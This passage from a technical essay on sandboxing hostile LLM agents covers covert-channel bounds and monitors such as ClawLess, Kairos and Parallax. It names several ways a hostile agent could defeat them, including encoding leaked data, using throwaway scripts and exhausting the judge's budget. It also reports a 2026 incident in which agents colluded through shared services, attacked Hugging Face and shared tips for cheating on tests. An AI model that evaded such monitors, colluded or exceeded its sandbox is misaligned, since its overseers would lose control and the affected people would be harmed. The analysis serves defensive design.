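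All these designs work best when the agent can plan without seeing the data. Costa and colleagues classed 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 44 per cent of its banking tasks as needing a plan that depends on what the agent finds. Repairing a build depends almost entirely on what the agent finds. It eventually has to read the log, the code and perhaps the customer records, and the owner then has to work out how much of that information it could leak.

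### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked whether a customer can have a service program that somebody else owns process confidential data, and be sure that the owner learns nothing beyond what is on the bill. The owner receives a copy of the bill because the service charges for its work.

Blocking the service's access to files and other programs is not enough to stop it from leaking data, because its owner still has to see the bill. If the service calculates the amount, it can choose one that reveals something about the data. The bill is then a covert channel, a way of passing information through something that was not meant to carry it.

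Lampson had two remedies, and the better one is to remove the channel. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains that the customer could do this by working out the bill, which the owner could then accept or reject. If the channel can't be removed, the customer should reduce its capacity as far as possible while keeping the service useful. Lampson suspected that complete confinement might not be achievable even for moderately complicated systems.

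An agent is in the same position as the service program. It has read the customer records and still has to tell someone how the repair is going.

### Counting the bits

Suppose the developer removes free text from the agent's reports and lets it choose only among eight fixed status messages, such as "tests running" or "build failed". A choice among *k* messages carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so each report carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After *n* reports, the agent has sent at most

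*n* × log₂ *k* bits.

A 256-bit key therefore needs 86 messages, because 85 carry only 255 bits. The calculation doesn't depend on how clever the agent is.

The bound depends on counting every choice the agent has. If the agent can also stay silent when a report is due, it has nine options, or about 3.17 bits, and 81 reporting times are enough. If it can choose when to report, the bound must also include the timing. A fixed schedule with compulsory reports removes both choices.

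A monitor can keep a running ledger of this capacity. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, gives each destination a budget of bits that refills at a fixed rate. The monitor estimates how much each message could secretly carry and deducts that amount. When the budget is empty, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages. If the budget starts at *B* bits and refills at *r* bits an hour, then over *t* hours the agent can send at most

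*B* + *rt* bits.

An agent that can leak 30 bits at the start and one more each hour could leak a 256-bit key in 226 hours, or about nine and a half days. Changing the key every week would be too infrequent, because up to 198 bits may have leaked by then. The other 58 bits leave about 3 × 10¹⁷ possibilities, which a well-funded attacker could search. To keep at least 128 bits unknown, the owner would have to change the key about every four days.

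The ledger has several blind spots:

- It is exact for a fixed list of messages but only an estimate for free text. An agent that writes a code change or an email has an enormous number of acceptable wordings, and a monitor that charged for all of them would exhaust the budget with the first paragraph.
- Metere's ledger has a separate budget for each destination. If one person can read ten destinations, the real limit is ten times higher. Several agents with a ledger each can add up in the same way.
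- It can't charge for an exit that doesn't pass through the monitor.
- It counts bits without knowing what they mean.

Metere aims to make stealing a key or a customer record too slow to be useful, and acknowledges that some leakage will remain because an agent can always reveal one bit by sending or not sending a message. That aim is reasonable if the damage grows with the amount stolen.

### When one bit is enough

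Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the number of leaked bits need not limit the harm. An ordinary program that leaks a customer's data through a faulty bill has no reason to favour one part of the data over another. But if the service and its owner can both reason about what they are doing, and share enough background knowledge to recognise the same fact as the most damaging one, the service only has to send the answer to one question, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. They don't have to use any of the channel's capacity to agree on the question, and the answer may take a single bit.

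Lampson's bound remains true in this case, because the owner still learns no more bits than the channel can carry. What fails is the step from "few bits" to "little harm". Schroeder de Witt holds that this step is sound only if at least one of three conditions is met:

- the sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not choose what to leak according to the effect
- the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same damaging fact
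- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact.

Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to convey the answer. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of one bit. If only one customer in a hundred has some medical condition, the entropy of whether a particular customer has it is about 0.08 bits.

A worst-case design assumes that the sender is strategic. The owner also cannot count on the sender and receiver lacking shared knowledge, because someone who planted a backdoor could have supplied it in advance, and two copies of one model know the same things. Schroeder de Witt's note cites experiments in which language models readily settled on the same conventions, but some of that work is preliminary, and the note reports no experiment of its own. Only the capacity condition remains, and an agent that can choose among eight status messages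 exceeds it with its first report.

The capacity condition is also weaker than it looks. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, a channel that carries half a bit satisfies the condition but can still let the receiver answer correctly 89 per cent of the time, which may do nearly as much damage as certainty. Schroeder de Witt says elsewhere in the note that limiting the harm would require the channel to carry almost no information about the damaging fact, which is a safer condition.

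In one respect the argument seems too pessimistic, because a limit on capacity does restrict even a strategic sender when the secret is hard to guess. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the receiver gives to secret *s* beforehand, and let *P*(*m* | *s*) be the probability that the agent sends message *m* when the secret is *s*. The receiver's best chance of guessing the secret after one of *k* messages is

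Σₘ maxₛ *p*(*s*) *P*(*m* | *s*) ≤ *k* × maxₛ *p*(*s*),

since no probability exceeds 1. One of eight status messages can therefore make a correct guess at most eight times as likely, whatever scheme the agent uses. For a random 256-bit key, the chance rises from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to at most 2⁻²⁵³, which is still negligible. So the classical reasoning works for keys and long passwords even when none of the listed reasons for trusting the sender applies. The capacity condition covers this case too, but the inequality shows how much protection is left.

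The same inequality is almost no reassurance about the medical condition. A stranger who guesses that a customer doesn't have it is already right 99 times in 100, and one leaked bit raises that to 100. The average improvement is tiny, but it comes entirely from the one customer in 100 who has the condition, which the stranger now knows.

It is debatable how new this argument is. Researchers who study quantitative information flow already measure a leak by its value to an attacker, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges. He argues that their models differ because they specify in advance what the attacker values, whereas strategic agents may find the most damaging fact for themselves. But a designer who assumes the worst would consider every such fact anyway. The practical lesson still holds, because someone who reads in a ledger that only three bits leaked today may relax even if those bits are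 damaging.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers should limit what any leftover communication could bring about. The surest way to protect a secret that amounts to a single yes or no is to keep it from the agent. If the developer can reproduce the failing test with invented customers, the agent can read every record and send out anything it has read without exposing a real customer. This won't always work, since some bugs appear only with the real data. An owner who has to hand over real records should decide beforehand which single fact about a customer would do the most damage if it leaked, and assume that it will leak.

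## Enforcement: turning rules into checks the agent cannot skip

Permissions, leases and labels protect nothing unless a program refuses the requests that violate them. In the build example, suppose the developer applies ClawLess's rule that the agent may not send anything over the network once it has read the customer records. The agent reads them, then uses the system call sendfile to ask Linux to copy the whole file to an outside server. ClawLess applies the rule to this request in three steps, and a mistake in any of them could leak the records.

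### From a rule to a system call

ClawLess checks the policy before the agent starts. It uses z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that tests whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. Each possible permission becomes a statement that is either true or false. The developer's configuration fixes the values, and the general rules limit which values can occur together. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a developer lets the agent execute a script. This makes NoExecute false for the script, but the script rule requires it to be true, so the solver reports a conflict.

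Such a check covers every entity in the model at once. But z3 has no built-in way to express "always", so someone has to either write the rule about the records with time as an explicit variable or leave it to the later steps. Lu and colleagues don't say which they do.

Next, a compiler translates permissions into rules about system calls. Programs need system calls to open files, use the network or start other programs, which makes them a natural place for a check. The translation is not one-to-one, however. Linux has calls that do almost the same thing, such as open and openat, and a single call may need several permissions. Because sendfile reads from a file *f* and writes to a socket *s*, the compiled rule has to be

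allow sendfile(*f*, *s*) only if Read ∈ *P*(*f*, Agent) and Write ∈ *P*(*s*, Agent).

Once the agent has read the records, the second condition is false and the request should fail. But the request would pass if the compiler listed sendfile only as a way of reading files. The monitor also has to treat an mmap call as a read, because mmap makes a file appear as part of a program's memory, and the program can then read the file without any further call.

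Lu and colleagues argue that the set of Linux system calls is now stable enough to map completely. Their published table lists about twenty of the several hundred calls as examples. They don't prove that the translation preserves the rules the solver checked, so the compiler is also part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

Finally, ClawLess attaches a small monitoring program to sys_enter, a point the Linux kernel reaches whenever a process makes a system call. The monitor looks up the call's number and jumps to the handler for it. The handler for read, for instance, takes the number the process uses for an open file, finds the file's path in a table, and checks the path against the policy. ClawLess can replace a handler while the system is running, which suits permissions that change during a task. But the monitor must record a read and withdraw network access in one indivisible step,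 or another part of the agent could send the data between the two actions.

This design has two worrying details. In the published code, nothing follows the jump to the handler, so a call without a handler would apparently go ahead unchecked, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. Also, gVisor processes most of the agent's system calls itself, so a program attached to the host's kernel would run mainly on the calls that gVisor makes. Lu and colleagues don't explain how the program and gVisor work together.

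### Observing a call and refusing it

ClawLess hooks sys_enter with a raw tracepoint, and tracepoints exist for observing the kernel. Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel, pointed out that the kernel ignores the value a raw tracepoint program returns, so the program can't refuse a call by returning an error. The functions available to it, listed in eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_RAW_TRACEPOINT*, include reading memory and sending a signal to a process, but none overrides the result of the call.

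The monitor could kill the process with a signal, but this is weaker than refusing the call. Linux acts on a signal only at safe points, usually when the call has finished. Tetragon is a security tool that can do either. According to its documentation, *Enforcement*, killing a process during a write doesn't guarantee that the data stays out of the file. In *Signaling from within*, Haesbaert tested what happened to various calls on four file systems when a monitor killed the process that made them.

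| Operation | Did it still take effect? |
|---|---|
| Deleting, renaming or truncating a file, or changing its permissions | Yes, on all four |
| Writing to a file | Yes on Btrfs, no on the other three |
| Writing to a pipe, which carries data to another process | Yes |
| Starting a new process | No |

Haesbaert's results show that if the agent's script tried to delete the failing tests, the script would be killed but the tests would still be deleted. Haesbaert didn't test sendfile or network connections, so the results don't show whether the customer records would get out.

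If ClawLess works as its description suggests, its guarantee is therefore weaker than claimed. It could ensure at most that a process terminates soon after attempting a forbidden action, not that the action never takes effect. That would contain a faulty program fairly well, but a hostile agent can have a throwaway script make the forbidden call and lose nothing that matters when the script terminates.

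Lu and colleagues may have built the software differently. Their example handler ends by calling a function named "check", and they don't describe what it does when a call is forbidden. Because gVisor carries out some calls itself, it could also refuse them. But the paper reports no measurements, so it offers no evidence that forbidden calls fail.

### When the arguments change after the check

Linux has a feature called seccomp, whose filters can refuse a system call before it runs. The filters can't follow pointers into memory, so they are immune to a kind of attack that the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes as common in systems that intercept calls. A call to open a file, for example, contains only the address in the process's memory where the file's name is stored. If a monitor reads the name there and approves it, another part of the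 same process can change it before the kernel reads it.

This immunity limits what the filter can check. It can inspect only the call's number and some plain values, so it could forbid sendfile altogether but not for the customer records alone. The Linux kernel documentation accordingly cautions that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

ClawLess's handler for `read` avoids part of the problem because it starts from a file descriptor, not a name. But the table of paths has to be filled when the agent opens the file, while the name is still in the agent's memory. If the monitor records one name and the kernel opens a different file, every later check on that descriptor will use the wrong path.

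A seccomp filter can also pass a call to a supervisor, a program outside the agent that can read the file name. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* mentions a race condition that the supervisor has to avoid even while reading the name. If the supervisor then lets the original call continue, the agent may have rewritten the arguments in the meantime. For this reason, the page states that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". It is safer for the supervisor to copy the name, open the file itself and hand the open file to the agent. The agent then holds something close to a capability, and later changes to its memory cannot affect which file was opened.

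For a design like ClawLess, the check probably fits best in the kernel's security-module hooks, which run just before a sensitive operation. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* describes how an administrator can enforce system-wide access rules by attaching programs to these hooks. If an attached program returns an error, the kernel blocks the operation. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* gives the example of blocking a process from creating a socket. The hooks also pass the program the kernel's own record of the object, which the agent can't rewrite.

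These hooks are also easy to misuse, because a return value of 0 normally means "allow" but means "deny" when the administrator attaches the program to a particular group of processes. Haesbaert considers them the preferred way to restrict access, though at the time of writing they worked mostly on one family of processors.

### What surrounds the agent

A correct check is useless if the agent can take over the kernel that runs the check. Lu and colleagues compare four ways of separating the agent from the host. The table adds what the host's owner has to trust in each case.

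| Technology | What separates the agent from the host | What the host's owner has to trust | Published flaws in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container (Docker) | Partitions inside the host's kernel | Docker and the whole host kernel | 37, five of them rated above 9 out of 10 |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A program that answers most system calls | gVisor and the part of the host kernel it uses | 1 |
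| Virtual machine (Kata Containers) | A second kernel, behind a hardware boundary | The software that runs the virtual machine, and the processor | Not given |
| Confidential container (CoCo) | A virtual machine that the processor also shields from the host | The same as for a virtual machine | Not given |

The counts favour gVisor, but they are a crude measure. The Docker count comes from a public list of flaws in Docker itself, so it omits flaws in the Linux kernel, which containers also depend on. A less widely used program may also have fewer known flaws because fewer people have looked for them.

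Lu and colleagues rate confidential containers the most secure because their security doesn't depend on the software that runs the virtual machine. That helps someone who runs private work on another company's computer. But here the owner wants to protect the host from a hostile agent, and shielding the agent's memory from the host doesn't do that. It could even make the agent harder to inspect.

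They prefer gVisor to a virtual machine because a virtual machine interferes with tasks that involve the host, and because setting one up requires privileges that they think cloud customers lack. Neither reason looks decisive, since *Kairos* runs agents in a small virtual machine and shares the working folder with it, which adds about two milliseconds to each file operation. *Kairos* also cites commercial services that already host agents in similar machines.

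Isolation alone doesn't restrict how an agent uses the access it has been given. Even if no agent could break out, which some critics doubt, an agent with a permitted connection could still send records out through it.

### Where to put the check

Suppose the agent is allowed to download components from the package service but not delete them. How much a monitor can tell about a deletion depends on where the monitor is placed.

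| Position of the check | What it sees | What it handles well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System call | Bytes going into a socket | Which files and connections a process may use | The meaning of the bytes |
| Tool call | A tool named "delete package" and the name of the package | Recipients, amounts and particular records | A script that contacts the service without the tool |
| Network exit | The service's address and, if the monitor can decrypt the traffic, the request to delete | Where data goes and what kind of request carries it | Damage to local files, and anything the service does afterwards |

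No single checkpoint position is enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to consist of several checkpoints, such as tool gateways and network proxies, as long as together they check every security-relevant action before it happens and cannot be bypassed. For the package service, the developer could block every connection except one through a proxy and keep the service's key in the tool gateway. A script that bypassed the tool could then reach the service but not log in.

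Most traffic is encrypted, so a network exit would normally see only an address. In *Kairos*, a proxy ends the encrypted connection, reads the request, and opens a new connection to the real destination. The software inside the virtual machine accepts this because the owner has installed the proxy's certificate there. The proxy can read every password and private message that passes through it, so it becomes a sensitive part of the trusted base.

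### Kairos: holding effects until they can be judged

The checks so far all allow or refuse an action when the agent requests it, which is often too early. Suppose the agent follows a web guide to set up the repository and installs a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing all of them would block ordinary work, but a malicious one could stay in the repository long after the repair.

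The monitor in *Kairos* can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. It keeps deferred file changes in a separate layer that only the agent sees. It can also hold a request that would change something on an outside server and give the agent a stand-in reply. But it must decide whether to allow a page fetch before the agent continues, because the agent needs the real reply. In the example, the agent carries on and makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send out the user's key, and the policy blocks it. A judge, by default a second language model, then reviews the whole sequence and discards the script.

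Explicit rules take precedence over everything else, including the judge's decisions. The monitor releases an effect by itself if the values that control it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to see the data it carries. It defers all other effects. A monitor that can withhold an effect and release it later can enforce strictly more policies than Schneider's monitors, which could only stop a program.

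Deferral helps less against a hostile agent. The judge must decide by the end of the task, so a script that waits a month before doing anything gives it no evidence to judge. The monitor also recognises sensitive data by comparing outgoing text with incoming text, so an agent can defeat the comparison by encoding the customer records. *Kairos* acknowledges that, against an agent that disguises data, it guarantees only that every effect passes through the monitor, not that the monitor decides correctly. The prototype also leaves the agent's credentials inside the virtual machine, where a hostile agent can read them.

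*Kairos* reports results on three sets of tests. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to work out what to do as it goes along. In AutoDojo, another model rewrites each injection over six rounds to try to get past the defence. All figures are percentages.

| Test and agent model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Tasks completed under attack |
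|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0 → 2.7 | 82.7 → 85.1 | 59.8 → 69.5 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8 → 1.7 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 55.5 → 37.1 |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 → 8.8 | 66.7 → 65.3 | – |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL let through even fewer attacks, 0.2 per cent, but completed only 38.0 per cent of the tasks without an attack. The fall in AgentDyn's last column came from held effects that later steps depended on. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. Repairing a build is more like AgentDyn's tasks than AgentDojo's, so a developer should expect some of this loss.

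The machinery itself adds little overhead. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 to each network request. The judge used 17.7 per cent more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in ordinary runs and 33.6 per cent more under attack. The judge wasn't needed often, because the policy released 83 per cent of effects directly in ordinary runs and 72 per cent under attack.

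An owner who doesn't want to rely on a language model as a judge can have the monitor refuse everything it would otherwise defer to the judge. In this strict mode, about as many attacks succeeded as with the judge, but the agent completed only half as many of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody was attacking (42.7 per cent).

### Parallax: separating reasoning from execution

ClawLess and Kairos put the agent and its tools inside one enclosure, while *Parallax* separates them. The process that talks to the language model can't open files or run commands, and it can use the network only to reach the model and a separate engine. It can only propose tool calls, and the engine carries out those that pass its checks. A short list of permitted messages is much easier to examine than several hundred system calls.

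The separation is weak where the engine runs code, because the engine has full access to the host and its checks don't inspect the contents of scripts. Once the engine approves a command that runs a script the agent wrote, the agent's code runs on the trusted side of the boundary, apparently without a further sandbox. This matters more for a coding agent, which constantly runs its own code, than for an assistant that handles email.

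At every start-up, before the model receives anything, the agent's process tries to write a file on the host, read a known file, open a forbidden connection and look into the engine's process. If any attempt succeeds, the system refuses to start. This test is useful because it catches some configuration mistakes with little effort, and such mistakes have caused more trouble in practice than broken sandboxes.

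Other features depend more on the agent's cooperation. The agent starts with no tools loaded and requests groups of them as needed, so a simple task exposes few tools to misuse. But the agent's own process handles these requests, so a hostile agent could load every tool. The engine also saves a copy of a file before overwriting or deleting it, so the user can undo the damage. By default it keeps 100 copies, which a hostile agent might displace by making 100 harmless edits. Restoring a file also can't retrieve data that has already been sent out.

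The engine blocks an action if a check crashes or times out, and a request to a person counts as refused after five minutes without an answer. The language model that judges ambiguous actions can make at most 100 decisions a day. *Parallax* describes the system as safe without this model, yet the model decided the outcome of 73 of the 280 test attacks. An agent that deliberately used up the daily limit would either gain some freedom or cause a good deal of legitimate work to be blocked.

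The checks in *Parallax* are slow compared with the two milliseconds in Kairos, though that figure excludes the judge. Written rules take less than a millisecond, but the stage with the trained classifier takes a median of 1.9 seconds and the language model takes 2.1 seconds. *Parallax* attributes most of the classifier's delay to how the prototype loads it, and predicts a large improvement.

The evaluation measured how many of 50 legitimate actions the engine blocked, not how many tasks were completed. Under the strictest settings, the engine blocked 36 per cent of them. If each action in a ten-step repair independently faced that risk, only about 1 per cent of repairs would finish without a block (0.64¹⁰). The default settings blocked no legitimate actions, but with a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6 per cent. At that rate, nearly half of all ten-step repairs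 would hit at least one block.

### Testing the boundary without the model's help

*Parallax* first tried the usual kind of test, in which a model meets an attack and decides how to respond. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused to propose any of the harmful actions, whether or not the engine's checks were on. The success rate was zero in every configuration, so the runs revealed nothing about the checks. (In a brief trial a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files.)

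A good score on a benchmark of known injections may reflect the model's resistance rather than the strength of the enforcement boundary, because an attack reaches the boundary only if the model first tries to carry it out. On AgentDojo, 53 per cent of the attacks on GPT-4.1 failed with no added defence. The injections also test only actions that the benchmark's designers thought of, whereas a hostile agent could try any action in any order and learn from each refusal.

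*Parallax* avoids this difficulty by submitting the harmful calls straight to the engine, a method it calls assume-compromise evaluation. All 280 calls go through with the checks off, so any that fail with the checks on were stopped by the checks. This is a clear improvement that other developers could easily copy. But it doesn't show whether the agent's process could bypass the engine, which only the four start-up probes examine.

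The benchmarks in *Kairos* provide even less evidence about its boundary. Their tools are simulations in a computer's memory, with no virtual machine to escape from, so an adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy could also use the names of tools and the roles of their arguments, which wouldn't be visible at the real boundary. The figure of 2.7 per cent is therefore evidence about the monitor's decisions when an ordinary model follows injected instructions. The guarantee that nothing leaves unchecked rests on the design, and *Kairos* measures only the speed of the real mechanism.

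A worst-case test would run a program the tester controls inside the real sandbox, with all the agent's permissions. The tester would know the policy and the monitor's design, see each refusal, and be able to try again. The attempts should include system calls and services that the policy never mentions, since those would reveal missing rules. For the build repair, the tester could add an invented customer to the records and look for that customer's details on an outside server, in both plain text and encoded form. The tester should also check that the test files still exist after each attempt, because a monitor that kills offending processes would log a success even if the files were gone.

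## Several agents at once: delegation, shared services and collusion

A sandbox that can contain one hostile program may still fail to contain several, and agents often work in groups. The agent in charge of a task, the orchestrator, can start sub-agents and give each part of the work. In the build repair, it might have one sub-agent run the failing test on the customer records while another looks for a missing component. Agents running unrelated tasks at the same time may also share a package service. A worst-case design has to assume that any of these agents may be hostile and that they may help one another.

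### What a sub-agent inherits

A hostile orchestrator could use delegation to escape its own limits. It could start a sub-agent with a permission that it lacks. It could also read the customer records, which ends its own network access, and then pass them to a sub-agent that still has network access because it has read nothing. To prevent both, the system has to make each sub-agent inherit its parent's restrictions and history.

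CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, requires authority to narrow each time it is delegated. Common access tokens don't ensure this. Muruaga points out that they can record who is acting for whom, but they don't calculate a narrower set of permissions for each new agent or take earlier actions into account.

Muruaga's design gives every agent a scope with four parts:

*S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*)

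*R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take, and *D* the classes of data it may handle. *X* is a set of forbidden pairs, which are types of action that must not both occur in one session. When an agent delegates, a gateway outside the agents combines the parent's scope with the limits for the child's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

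Permissions can therefore only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate. Suppose the developer delegates the repair to an orchestrator, which delegates the failing test to a test agent. At the second hop, the gateway would calculate:

| | Orchestrator | Limits for the test agent's role | What the test agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Repository, customer records, package service | Repository, customer records, test database | Repository, customer records |
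| Action types | Read private data, write, send outside | Read private data, write, delete | Read private data, write |
| Data classes | Public, restricted | Public, restricted | Public, restricted |
| Forbidden pairs | Read private data and send outside | Read private data and delete | Both pairs |

The role would allow the test agent to use a test database, but the orchestrator can't pass on access to the database because it has none itself.

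### Forbidden pairs across agents

The gateway keeps one record per session of the action types any agent has used, and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. If the test agent reads the customer records, the orchestrator can no longer send anything outside, even though it never opened them. The rule applies in either order, which makes it stricter than ClawLess's. Once the orchestrator has fetched a component, no agent in the session may read the records.

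The test agent's list includes the pair "read private data and send outside", although the test agent can't send. Muruaga treats such a pair as automatically satisfied. That is true of the test agent's own actions, but if the orchestrator has already sent something, the test agent's read would complete the pair. Software that dropped such pairs as redundant would reopen the gap that the shared history is supposed to close.

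Muruaga proves that no permitted series of actions can produce a prohibited outcome, on three conditions:

- **The list is complete.** Every prohibited outcome must need at least one pair on the list. In a test with 544 data-stealing attacks, the full list stopped all of them, but 39.9 per cent succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair.
- **The gateway decides one request at a time.** Otherwise one sub-agent could ask to read while another asks to send, and neither check would see the other action.
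- **The list stays fixed during the session.** The developer may exempt a pair that the task needs, but only before the agents start.

Some attacks avoid every forbidden pair of actions. For example, an agent could read a private file, write the contents into another document and then send that document to someone inside the company. Muruaga's software can also forbid sequences of three or more actions, which stopped such an attack in testing.

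### A limit on damage

Muruaga also gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the harm is to undo and how sensitive the data is. Each agent has a ceiling on the total it may use. For an agent *p* with resources *R*(*p*), ceiling β(*p*) and amount already used *u*(*p*), the resources still within reach are

Reach(*p*) = {*r* ∈ *R*(*p*) : damage(*r*) ≤ β(*p*) − *u*(*p*)}.

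The guarantee is that

Reach(child) ⊆ Reach(parent).

This holds because the child has no resource that its parent lacks, its ceiling is no higher, and it inherits the amount its parent has used.

Suppose the developer sets a ceiling of 1.7. Muruaga's default multiplies it by 0.7 at each hop, so the orchestrator gets 1.19 and the test agent about 0.83. Suppose also that each use of the repository counts 0.40 against the ceiling and each use of the customer records counts 0.72, Muruaga's sample values for a shared document and a customer record. After the orchestrator has used the repository once, it has 0.79 left and can still open the records. The test agent inherits the orchestrator's count, so it has about 0.43 left, enough for the repository but not for the records. If the test agent's count started at zero, it could open the records too, and an orchestrator that had used up its allowance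 could start another test agent.

The inheritance condition has to hold throughout the session, so the test agent's count must also rise when the orchestrator uses something later. The simplest way to ensure this is a single counter for the whole session. That would also limit the total for several sub-agents of the same parent, which the theorem doesn't do because it compares agents along one chain. With separate counts, ten test agents could each use the repository once, for a total of 4.0, although the developer's ceiling was 1.7.

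The guarantee is also only as meaningful as the scores. It requires the scores to be consistent but not accurate, so it would still hold if someone gave the production database a score of 0.01.

### Where the session ends

Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight hops, and the software allowed or refused each one as intended. It also stopped 23 of 24 attack variants in a separate set. The attack that succeeded read data in one session and sent it in another. The gateway keeps its record of past actions for only one session, and Muruaga's threat model assumes that the attacker can't act across sessions.

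This assumption seems modest for a single agent, since the owner can discard the context and notes between tasks. When hundreds of agents run at once, it means that no session can pass information to any other. Whether that holds depends on every cache, log and shared service the agents can reach, and a gateway that checks their tool calls one by one can't establish it.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

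In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some of its usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in its own sandbox, without access to the internet or to the other agents. An internal OpenAI package service supplied their software.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of these agents communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are approximate, partly because METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

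*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that failed:

| What should have contained the agents | What undermined it | Principle that failed |
|---|---|---|
| They had no direct connection to the internet | The package service could make outside requests for them | Complete mediation |
| Each run had its own sandbox | All the runs could write to the same service and read from it | Secure information flow |
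| They had access to the service only to fetch packages | That access let them reach arbitrary internet addresses | Least privilege |

The incident tests the assumption about sessions, though not Muruaga's gateway itself, which OpenAI wasn't using. If each run had been a separate session, it would have had its own history and a full budget. One agent could have obtained a credential and another used it, without either completing a forbidden pair. The limit on damage would have applied to each agent separately, with no useful limit on the total damage from all 700.

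The agents also delegated work in a way that no gateway would have recorded, by sending messages without transferring permissions. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. Under Muruaga's rule that messages from other agents are data and never grant authority, such a message could not have changed the agent's permissions, but it could still have persuaded the agent.

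### Shared services as entities

ClawLess couldn't express the separation OpenAI wanted. It has one scope for all agents, so *P*(*e*, Agent) doesn't distinguish between them. It represents a remote package service only as a socket through which the agent may send and receive. A model for many agents needs a separate scope for each run. It also needs to list each shared service twice, once as something agents can change and once as something that can act, with its own permissions.

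The separation itself is then easy to state. Let *W*(*i*) be everything that run *i* can change and *O*(*j*) everything that run *j* can observe. The runs are separate only if

*W*(*i*) ∩ *O*(*j*) = ∅ whenever *i* ≠ *j*.

"Change" has to include side effects. According to METR, the package service wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity apart, and agents could notice what others were installing before any of them tried to communicate. Fetching a package therefore counts as a change if another run can see that it happened. Read strictly, the condition also covers delays caused by a busy processor. In practice, an owner may have to remove the large channels and limit the capacity of the covert ones.

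For the build repair, the developer could give each run its own offline copy of the package service, stocked in advance with approved components. This would satisfy the condition for packages, but a repair that needed an unexpected component would have to wait.

An agent that can post to the internet has far more places to leave a message. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a public German wiki as a message board to share tips for cheating on tests. A few days later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more such sites. A company can list its own shared services and wipe them between runs, but it can't do that for every page the public can edit, so it has to control what its agents can send out.

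Giving agents separate owners doesn't solve the problem either. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who observes that agents changed what other agents did by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. If personal agents exchanged such instructions by email or in shared documents, Green argues, they would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. Nobody could then apply one policy to all the agents.

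### Copies as one coalition

If the owner can't show that two runs are separate, the safe course is to treat them as one attacker with one history, one budget and the permissions of both. The credential reader and the downloader in the earlier example, which share a package cache, would count as a single agent that can read the credentials and use the network.

A coalition can also do things that none of its members could do alone. Suppose an escape requires two separate flaws, and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each. A lone agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding both, so the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents escapes is about 0.12 per cent. If the agents share what they find, different agents can find the two flaws, and the chance of an escape rises to (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰)², or about 49 per cent, roughly 400 times as high. The calculation assumes that discoveries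 are independent, which is doubtful if the agents are copies of one model, but it shows why a test with one agent is weak evidence of what a thousand communicating agents could do.

Relying on each agent to pursue its own score would also be unsafe. METR found that some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others.

Defining the coalition as "all copies of a model" may be too narrow. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in METR's investigation, attributes about 5 per cent of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest to an internal research model. Not every copy joined in, however. METR puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands, and OpenAI quotes some that found the message board and refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical. A few took destructive action to stop a transfer of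 private data. The coalition assumption is still a worst case rather than a prediction, because a guarantee can't depend on there being enough dissenters.

Assuming that agents collude is very restrictive if the owner applies the assumption by merging all their histories. If one agent read customer records, a thousand others could then lose network access. It is usually better to remove the shared channels, or to give each agent so few permissions that even the combined set would be tolerable.

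### Can outside defences contain a capable agent?

The incident strengthened the objection that a capable enough agent will break any barrier around it. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who reached a similar conclusion about ordinary virtual machines, because they offer too much to attack and even a harmless feature such as a display gives an attacker more to work with.

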